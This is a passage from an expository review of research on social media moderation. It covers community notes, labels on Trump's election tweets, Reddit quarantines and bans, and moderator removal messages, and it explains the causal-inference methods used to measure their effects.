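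These results are compatible because Pisani and colleagues modelled retweets, not opinions, and a less segregated audience isn't necessarily less hostile. In Araújo's model, where distant opinions repel people, more contact across the divide made polarization worse. The Italian model also tends to exaggerate segregation, and it doesn't account for changes in what politicians and news outlets post.

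Stray and colleagues reply that the wider effects should strengthen the benefits they found. They cite experiments in which less polarized users liked and shared less polarizing content, and they expect politicians and journalists to adapt to a ranking that favours constructive posts. They also point out that their extension could not reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling. This is a reasonable case for expecting a larger benefit, but it assumes that the direct effect is a benefit. For Diverse Approval and Challenging Stereotypes, the data are still consistent with a small harm, which the wider effects could amplify.

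In the Facebook voting experiment, counting friends' votes made the effect five to six times as large. If hostility spread in the same way, a direct backfire of 0.024 standard deviations would grow to about 0.14, and the average fall of 0.027 that Stray and colleagues measured would grow to about 0.15. Nobody has shown that feelings about political parties spread as voting did, so these figures only illustrate how a small individual effect could become a large collective one.

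Researchers could measure the collective effect by randomizing whole groups of connected users instead of individuals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend recruiting parts of a network together for this reason. Nextdoor would be a good place to try this because its members deal mainly with people who live nearby. The company could filter offensive posts for everyone in some towns and for no one in others, then compare how conversations develop in the two groups of towns.

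## Before-and-after studies of labels, notes and bans on live platforms

Platforms rarely withhold a label or a ban from a random group of users, so most evidence about measures in everyday use comes from outside researchers who collect public posts and compare what happened before and after a platform acted. These researchers observe real behaviour, sometimes across millions of posts, but they do not choose which posts and users the platform acts on.

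### Comparisons without random assignment

Platforms tend to act on posts that are already spreading fast, so a label can seem to backfire even when it reduces reposts. Suppose a false post gets 100 reposts in the hour before a platform labels it and 150 in the hour after. If similar posts without a label went from 100 to 200 over the same two hours, the label probably cut reposts by a quarter. Reposts also decline as a post ages, so a label added after the peak will seem to work even if nobody reads it.

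A difference-in-differences study compares the two changes. In the example, reposts grew by a factor of 1.5 with the label and 2 without it, and 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, so the label's estimated effect is a 25 per cent reduction in reposts. The method assumes that both kinds of post would have changed in the same proportion if the platform had done nothing. Researchers can check whether the two groups changed in similar proportions before the labels were applied, but they can't observe how the labelled posts would have spread without labels.

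The results depend heavily on which unlabelled posts researchers choose for comparison. In a matched study, each labelled post is paired with an unlabelled one on a similar topic, from an author with a similar number of followers. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of research presented at a conference on social media, warns that matching only deals with differences that researchers have measured, and calls the rest "unmeasured confounding". If moderators hear about a post from a journalist who can tell that it is about to take off, matching on followers and topic will not correct for that.

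A synthetic control uses several comparison posts instead of one. For a post with a community note, researchers can take posts whose proposed notes never appeared and average their histories so that the average closely follows the noted post until its note appears. This works better for posts that were already gaining attention, because the average rises at a similar rate before the note. It still fails if something else happened to the noted post at the same moment, such as a celebrity sharing it.

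Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. X publishes a note once its helpfulness score reaches 0.4, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* A post whose note scores 0.41 should be much like one whose note scores 0.39, except that the public can see only the first note. This comes closest to random assignment, but it measures the effect only for notes that barely passed. Other researchers use the moment of publication as the cut-off and compare the hours on either side. That brings back part of the original problem, because a burst of attention to a post may also bring in the ratings that get its note published.

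### Labels on Trump's election tweets

In *I Won the Election!*, Zannettou (2021) found that labelled posts got more engagement, based on 2,244 tweets that Twitter labelled in 2020, most of them about the US election. The analysis did not account for when each label appeared, and Zannettou thought many of the tweets were probably already popular when Twitter labelled them.

Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation*, studied a single author, so differences in fame between authors could not affect the comparison. They followed Trump's political tweets from 1 November 2020 to 8 January 2021, when Twitter suspended his account. Of these 1,149 tweets, 303 carried a label calling them disputed or potentially misleading (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021). On a few others, Twitter added a warning and also stopped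 people from retweeting, replying or liking.

Labelled and unlabelled tweets gained retweets at a similar pace for about two hours. After that, the labelled ones kept spreading longer and ended up with more retweets. They also received the most likes, even though the accounts that retweeted unlabelled tweets had more followers on average.

The label may have drawn attention to the tweets, or tweets about election fraud may have interested people for longer. The labels may also have reduced the spread of tweets that would otherwise have gone even further. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data, whereas Zannettou leans towards prior popularity as the explanation.

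Twitter did sometimes act on fast-rising posts. The blocked tweets spread faster in their first hour than tweets in either of the other groups. Twitter usually blocked them within that hour, and their retweets then stopped.

On Facebook and Instagram, messages that Twitter had labelled appeared on public pages about as often as messages it had left alone. If the labelled messages had been more popular everywhere, they should have appeared more often there too. This is weak evidence that the labels backfired, though Sanderson and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. Twitter's users may have cared more about election claims than Facebook's did, and Facebook was taking its own measures against election misinformation at the time.

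A backfire would conflict with most survey experiments, in which labels reduced both belief and willingness to share. It would be consistent with Blanchar and Norris's experiment, in which tags made false election claims seem more truthful to politically knowledgeable Trump voters. Such voters may have been common among the people who retweeted Trump. To settle whether the labels backfired, researchers would need to know when each label was added and have a set of unlabelled Trump tweets that had spread in the same way up to that time. Even 1,149 tweets might not include enough close matches.

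### How much community notes reduce reposts

Studies of community notes have better data, because X publishes each note's history, including when it appeared. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) combined these records with minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. Users had proposed a note on every post, but X had published only some of the notes.

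The researchers matched each post that had a visible note with one whose note had stayed hidden, using characteristics of the author and the post. They assigned the second post an imaginary time for its note to appear, when it was the same age as the first post had been when its note appeared, and compared the change in reposts before and after. Visible notes cut subsequent reposts by 62.0 per cent on average (99 per cent confidence interval 61.5 to 62.5). The two groups did not differ significantly in the four hours before the notes appeared, which makes it less likely that reposts of the noted posts were already falling faster.

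The interval is narrow because the sample is large, and it does not account for the risk that the matching missed something. But studies using other methods also found fewer reposts. One from 2025 compared noted posts with synthetic controls, and *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) reports that likes and replies fell too. It also cites Wojcik and colleagues, who found in 2022 that notes could reduce reposts by up to 34 per cent.

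The effect grew from 38.6 per cent in the first hour to 68.2 per cent in the twelfth. One plausible reason is that reposts lead to further reposts. If every reader becomes 30 per cent less likely to repost, the first wave shrinks by 30 per cent, and because each wave depends on the one before, the second shrinks by about half and the third by about two-thirds. A modest effect on each reader can therefore become a large effect on a post's spread, which a survey of separate individuals would not measure.

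Yet most of the spread happens before a note appears. The typical published note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while noted posts had received half of their first 36 hours' reposts after an average of 6.25 hours. If the remaining reposts halve every 6.25 hours, the share still to come after 18.1 hours is

0.5^(18.1 ÷ 6.25) = 0.13

A late note that cuts the remaining reposts by half or slightly more lowers the total number of reposts by only 7 or 8 per cent. A note after six hours, when about half the reposts are still to come, would lower the total by about a third. Augenstein and colleagues cite a study in which the crowd was faster than professional fact-checkers in fewer than 6 per cent of cases, so notes have not solved the problem of delay.

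This helps explain an apparent contradiction. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that the programme reduced retweets or likes of misleading tweets. They first released their analysis in July 2023, before the study that found a cut of about 60 per cent, but a journal published it only in November 2024. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, describe it as the more recent of the two, which makes it sound like a correction.

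The two studies also measured different things. The earlier one compared tweets from before and after the launch of public notes, in the United States on 6 October 2022 and worldwide on 11 December. It counted all of a tweet's engagement, including any from before its note appeared. The later one measured what happened to individual posts after their notes became visible.

The earlier data also end in April 2023, when notes seem to have been weaker. According to the later study, notes cut reposts by about 25 per cent in the programme's first two months and by about 70 per cent by the study's final month. If a tenth of misleading posts got a note, each with 13 per cent of its reposts still to come, cutting those remaining reposts by 25 per cent would lower total reposts of misleading posts by about 0.3 per cent, which is too small a change for any study of this kind to detect.

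The roll-out study also shows how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. After the worldwide launch, engagement fell for tweets that contributors had checked, whether or not they had judged them misleading. When the researchers looked only at authors whose tweets contributors had checked both before and after the launch, the fall disappeared. At least part of it came from a change in whose tweets contributors chose to check.

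### Authors who delete their posts

A visible note also makes an author more likely to delete the post. In the matched study, authors deleted 17.3 per cent of posts with visible notes and 9.8 per cent of posts with hidden ones. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that visible notes roughly doubled the odds of deletion.

*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* used the cut-off in helpfulness scores instead. According to the University of Rochester, the researchers examined 264,600 posts from the summer of 2024 and early 2025 and found that users were 32 per cent more likely to delete a post if it had a public note. If users would have deleted 10 per cent of such posts without a note, they would delete 13.2 per cent with one. The smaller effect may be more reliable because the two groups are more alike, or it may be smaller because notes that barely pass are less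 convincing.

Huaxia Rui, one of the researchers, attributes the deletions to users' concern for their reputations, and verified users were especially quick to delete. In the Twitter experiment, by contrast, users retweeted slightly less reliable news after bots publicly corrected them. Both results could be right, since people may delete an embarrassing post without becoming more careful about what they share next. The notes also appeared within hours or days, whereas the bots replied to tweets that were months old.

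### Late notes, angry replies and loyal followers

Notes that appeared four to eight hours after a post cut its reposts by 68 per cent, and those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours still cut them by 46 per cent. The repost data therefore show no sign, during a post's first day, that a late note revives a post people had stopped sharing. A revival could occur because readers who missed the post the first time may share it to mock or defend it.

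But the researchers tracked each post for only 36 hours. A few very slow notes raise the average delay to 61.4 hours, so the study missed the late notes that might revive an old post. To check for this effect, researchers would need to follow posts for several weeks and compare old posts that get a note with equally old posts that do not.

*Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2024) compared 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts before and after a community note appeared on each post. Anger in the replies rose by 13.2 per cent, disgust by 4.7 per cent and moral outrage, which the researchers define as a mixture of the two, by 16.0 per cent. The increases were larger for political posts.

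These are relative changes, so if anger made up 20 per cent of the emotion in replies before a note, it would make up about 22.6 per cent afterwards. The researchers interpreted the anger as a reaction to being misled. They considered whether partisans were angry about the note itself, but a manual check suggested that most replies were about the post or its author.

A note may also change who replies. People who agree with the post might decide not to say so once a note has contradicted it, which would leave a larger share of critics. Average anger would then rise even if nobody became angrier. Total anger could even fall. If a note reduced the number of replies by 20 per cent and raised their average anger by 13 per cent, total anger under the post would fall by about 10 per cent.

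Anger at the person who wrote a false post counts as a backfire only if the platform wanted notes to make discussion calmer as well as to reduce belief and sharing. Anger also doesn't mean that a note has failed to persuade, as Donati and Song found with comments on a Facebook advertisement.

Authors seem to lose few followers when their posts receive a note. Borenstein and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Wirtschafter and Majumder in which authors gained followers, likes and engagement after receiving one. Here too, virality could explain the gains, because a post that goes viral attracts both followers and notes.

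Bobek and Pröllochs dealt with this by using differences in how quickly notes appeared. They collected daily follower counts for the accounts that published 3,516 posts in 2024, from a week before each post to two weeks after it. They could then compare an account whose post got a visible note on the first day with accounts whose posts were just as old but had no visible note yet. They found no meaningful loss of followers.

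That suggests the gains in the earlier analysis came from the viral post, not the note. The result also conflicts with surveys in which people say they would unfollow someone who spreads misinformation. However, Bobek and Pröllochs left out accounts with 500 followers or fewer and the small group of users with more than ten notes, so their result provides little evidence about people who post falsehoods for a living, whose followers may enjoy seeing them defy the fact-checkers.

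### Posts without notes

No published study appears to have measured whether community notes on some posts make people believe or share other posts more, which would be an implied truth effect. The studies of reposts use posts without visible notes for comparison, but they cannot detect this effect. If the programme makes people trust the comparison posts more, it does so both before and after the imaginary publication time assigned to them, so the change between the two periods stays the same.

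The roll-out study comes closer because it includes tweets from before notes were public. It found no overall effect, possibly because a rise in sharing of tweets without notes offset a fall in sharing of tweets with them. But the lateness and scarcity of notes can explain that result on their own. A direct test would compare how far the same authors' misleading tweets without notes spread before and after the launch.

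The closest evidence is about authors' tweets as a whole. In *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Approach Tackling Misinformation Affect Audience Engagement?*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues averaged the likes on all the tweets an author posted each month, with and without notes, and compared the averages with a statistical prediction of what would have happened without the author's first note. They estimated that likes per tweet were about 42 per cent higher than predicted in the first month after that note, then between 16 and 34 per cent lower over the next four months.

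The first-month rise could come entirely from the tweet that drew the note. For example, an author who posts 50 tweets a month and usually gets 100 likes on each will average 140 if one tweet gets 2,100 and the other 49 do no better than usual. That is a rise of 40 per cent, even if the note had no effect.

The later fall is just as hard to attribute to notes. The data end in January 2023, so authors observed in their fifth month must have received their first note by September 2022, when only pilot participants could see notes. Interest may have faded after a viral month, or the authors may have changed what they posted.

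Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Affect Audience and Author Responses?* that users posted less after receiving a note, but the quality of their posts did not change significantly. This agrees with the 2026 finding that notes did not reduce corrected users' misleading posts overall. If a user posts less at the same quality, the number of misleading posts should fall slightly, but the share of their posts that are misleading should not.

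### Reddit's quarantines and bans

Reddit can remove individual posts, quarantine a community (usually by warning visitors and making it harder to find), or close it. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compiles records of 25 such measures taken between 2015 and 2023, covering 339,125 users and nearly 39 million messages from the three months before and after each measure.

The changes below are calculated from their published counts. They cover people who had written at least ten messages in the community during the three months before.

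| Community | Measure | Change in users posting there | Change in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Braincels | Quarantine, 2018 | −68% | −65% |
| r/The_Donald | Quarantine, 2019 | −24% | −21% |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | Quarantine, 2019 | −26% | −31% |
| r/Ask_Reddit | Post removals, 2022 | −20% | −37% |
| r/science | Post removals, 2022 | −25% | −52% |

When a study selects the most active members of a community, some of them will be less active three months later whatever the platform does, so the first three rows don't by themselves show that quarantines drive people away. The last two rows give a rough idea of this turnover, since removing individual posts is a far milder measure than quarantining a community. The share of users who disappeared was about the same in r/science as in r/The_Donald. The comparison isn't clean, because the removals may also have driven some people away, but only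 the fall in r/Braincels clearly stands out.

The counts also do not show how people behaved. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, summarize earlier research finding that measures to reduce a community's visibility cut the number of newcomers but did not significantly change how existing members wrote. They also cite work on the successive measures against r/The_Donald that found counter-intuitive effects, including greater polarization.

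The evidence on average behaviour is more favourable for bans. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied Reddit's 2015 bans of hateful communities. Tessa and colleagues, in their paper on control theory, cite that study among those in which many users left or became less toxic. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, cite it for the claim that bans often displace harmful behaviour instead of eliminating it. A ban can have both effects if some members move to another site and those who stay behave better.

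In June 2020 Reddit closed many more communities in what researchers call the Great Ban. According to Tessa, Moreo and colleagues, the most active contributors often left, while casual users changed how they wrote. Cima and colleagues found that a small but notable group responded with highly toxic comments. Thomas and Wahedi studied Facebook's removal of hate networks in 2023, and Tessa and colleagues also cite their work as evidence that smaller groups may become more toxic for a time.

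The size of this angry minority is hard to estimate, because some users' comments would have become more toxic without a ban. In the corrections experiment with an untreated control group, many people in that group raised their belief in a false claim without reading anything. Toxicity scores from a few dozen comments probably vary in the same way. To count the users a ban made more toxic, researchers would have to subtract the number of similar users whose toxicity rose over the same months in communities that Reddit left open.

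The Nextdoor trials, in which hiding offensive posts had no detectable effect on anyone's behaviour, do not contradict these results. Most Nextdoor users did not know the filter existed, whereas members cannot miss a ban, which also takes away a place where they talked to one another.

### Where banned material goes

Cerulli and colleagues also recorded what members of communities that were shut down did elsewhere. In the three months before Reddit banned r/ChapoTrapHouse in June 2020, its regular members wrote 866,000 messages there and 1.27 million in other parts of Reddit. Their messages in other parts of Reddit barely rose, to 1.28 million in the three months after the ban, so their total output on Reddit fell by 40 per cent.

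Former members' activity elsewhere on Reddit barely changed after the community closed. If it would otherwise have fallen by 20 per cent through ordinary turnover, then about 260,000 messages moved there, or 30 per cent of what the closed community had lost. The counts do not show whether these messages were abusive, and they exclude anything former members wrote on other sites.

Some banned communities moved together to other sites. Cerulli and colleagues include data from Voat, a rival site to which several groups of Reddit users migrated. Tessa and colleagues cite Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) on the problem of migration. A community that shrinks when it moves may be more extreme on average but may still do less harm in total.

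Single messages can also move to other platforms. The Trump tweets that Twitter blocked appeared more often on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit than his other tweets did. On Reddit, people posted them in communities with more than five times as many followers as those where his other tweets appeared. People may have been using other sites to spread what they could no longer retweet, or protesting against the block. But the blocked tweets had also spread fastest before Twitter acted, so they might have done well elsewhere anyway. On Instagram, they got fewer likes and comments than his other tweets, which does not suggest that people were eager for forbidden material.

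Users can also stay on the platform and change their vocabulary. Chancellor and colleagues found in 2016 that when Instagram blocked tags that promoted eating disorders, users replaced them with variants, such as deliberate misspellings. To learn whether the block reduced the material, researchers have to count the old and new tags together and keep finding new spellings. Counting only the blocked tags would miss the variants, and the variants alone would show very rapid growth because hardly anyone had needed them before.

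A variant is also harder for moderators to find. But it may be harder for newcomers to find too, and one purpose of a block is to keep vulnerable people from stumbling on such material. A block could therefore fail with committed members and still protect others. Counts of posts cannot show whether this happened without information about who saw them.

### Predicting who will react badly

If platforms could identify the minority who react badly, they could treat those users differently. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues examined 16,828 users affected by the Great Ban and described each with 753 measures of earlier behaviour, writing style, relationships and psychology. They sorted users into five groups, from a large decrease to a large increase, separately for how much they posted, how toxic their comments were and how many communities they took part in.

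A small set of measures helped predict all three outcomes, and many of the others added little. Changes in activity and toxicity were easier to predict than changes in the range of communities. However, the researchers estimated only what share of a population would fall into each group, not which users would. A platform could use such an estimate to decide whether a ban was worth the risk, but not to choose which users to exempt.

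Predicting who will react badly to a ban is much harder when few people do. For example, if 50 of 1,000 banned users would become more toxic, a test that correctly classifies 80 per cent of them and 80 per cent of the rest would flag 40 of the 50, along with 190 of the other 950. Fewer than one in five flagged users would have reacted badly, so a platform that exempted everyone flagged would mostly exempt people whom the ban would have helped or left unchanged.

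An alternative is to change the message that everybody receives. Zhou, Young and colleagues examined 11.8 million cases between 2021 and 2025 in which Reddit moderators removed content and left the user an explanation. They classed users as withdrawing if they posted far less than before, resisting if they kept breaking rules and moderators removed more of their content, and complying if they did neither.

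Users messaged by bots complied the most and withdrew the least. Those messaged from a shared account for the whole moderating team withdrew the most, and those messaged from a moderator's personal account fell in between. Perhaps people take a bot's message less personally, which would fit the idea that reactance is resistance to being controlled by someone. But bots probably handle many simple errors, such as a missing title tag, and the people who make them are easy to correct. Differences in resistance were too small to matter, since most users in every group had nothing further removed.

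The effect of the wording depended mainly on the offence. For routine violations, longer explanations, references to the size of the community and addressing the user directly were associated with less resistance. For serious violations, such as harmful or illegal content, the same techniques could backfire, while emphatic messages and appeals to the good of others worked better. This resembles the trial of bots that answered insults on Reddit, where expressions of appreciation reduced the number of insults from frequent offenders. The evidence is tentative in both cases. Zhou, Young and colleagues tested 480 combinations, of which 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

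Everyone in the data had something removed, so the study can compare messages but cannot show whether removal itself improved or worsened behaviour. Its definition of compliance is also generous, because it includes users who learn to avoid a keyword filter, post as much as before and have nothing more removed. The Instagram users who misspelled their tags would also have counted as complying until moderators noticed.

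Instead of making predictions about individuals, platforms might also monitor the results of their measures and adjust them. Tessa and colleagues tested this in simulations of a platform where software repeatedly checked the overall amount of harm and activity before choosing between warnings, removals and bans. The software used severe measures more selectively than fixed strategies did and recovered better from a sudden surge of harmful content. The simulated users reacted according to estimates from earlier research, so the advantage on a real platform would depend partly on how accurately those estimates describe the people who react badly.
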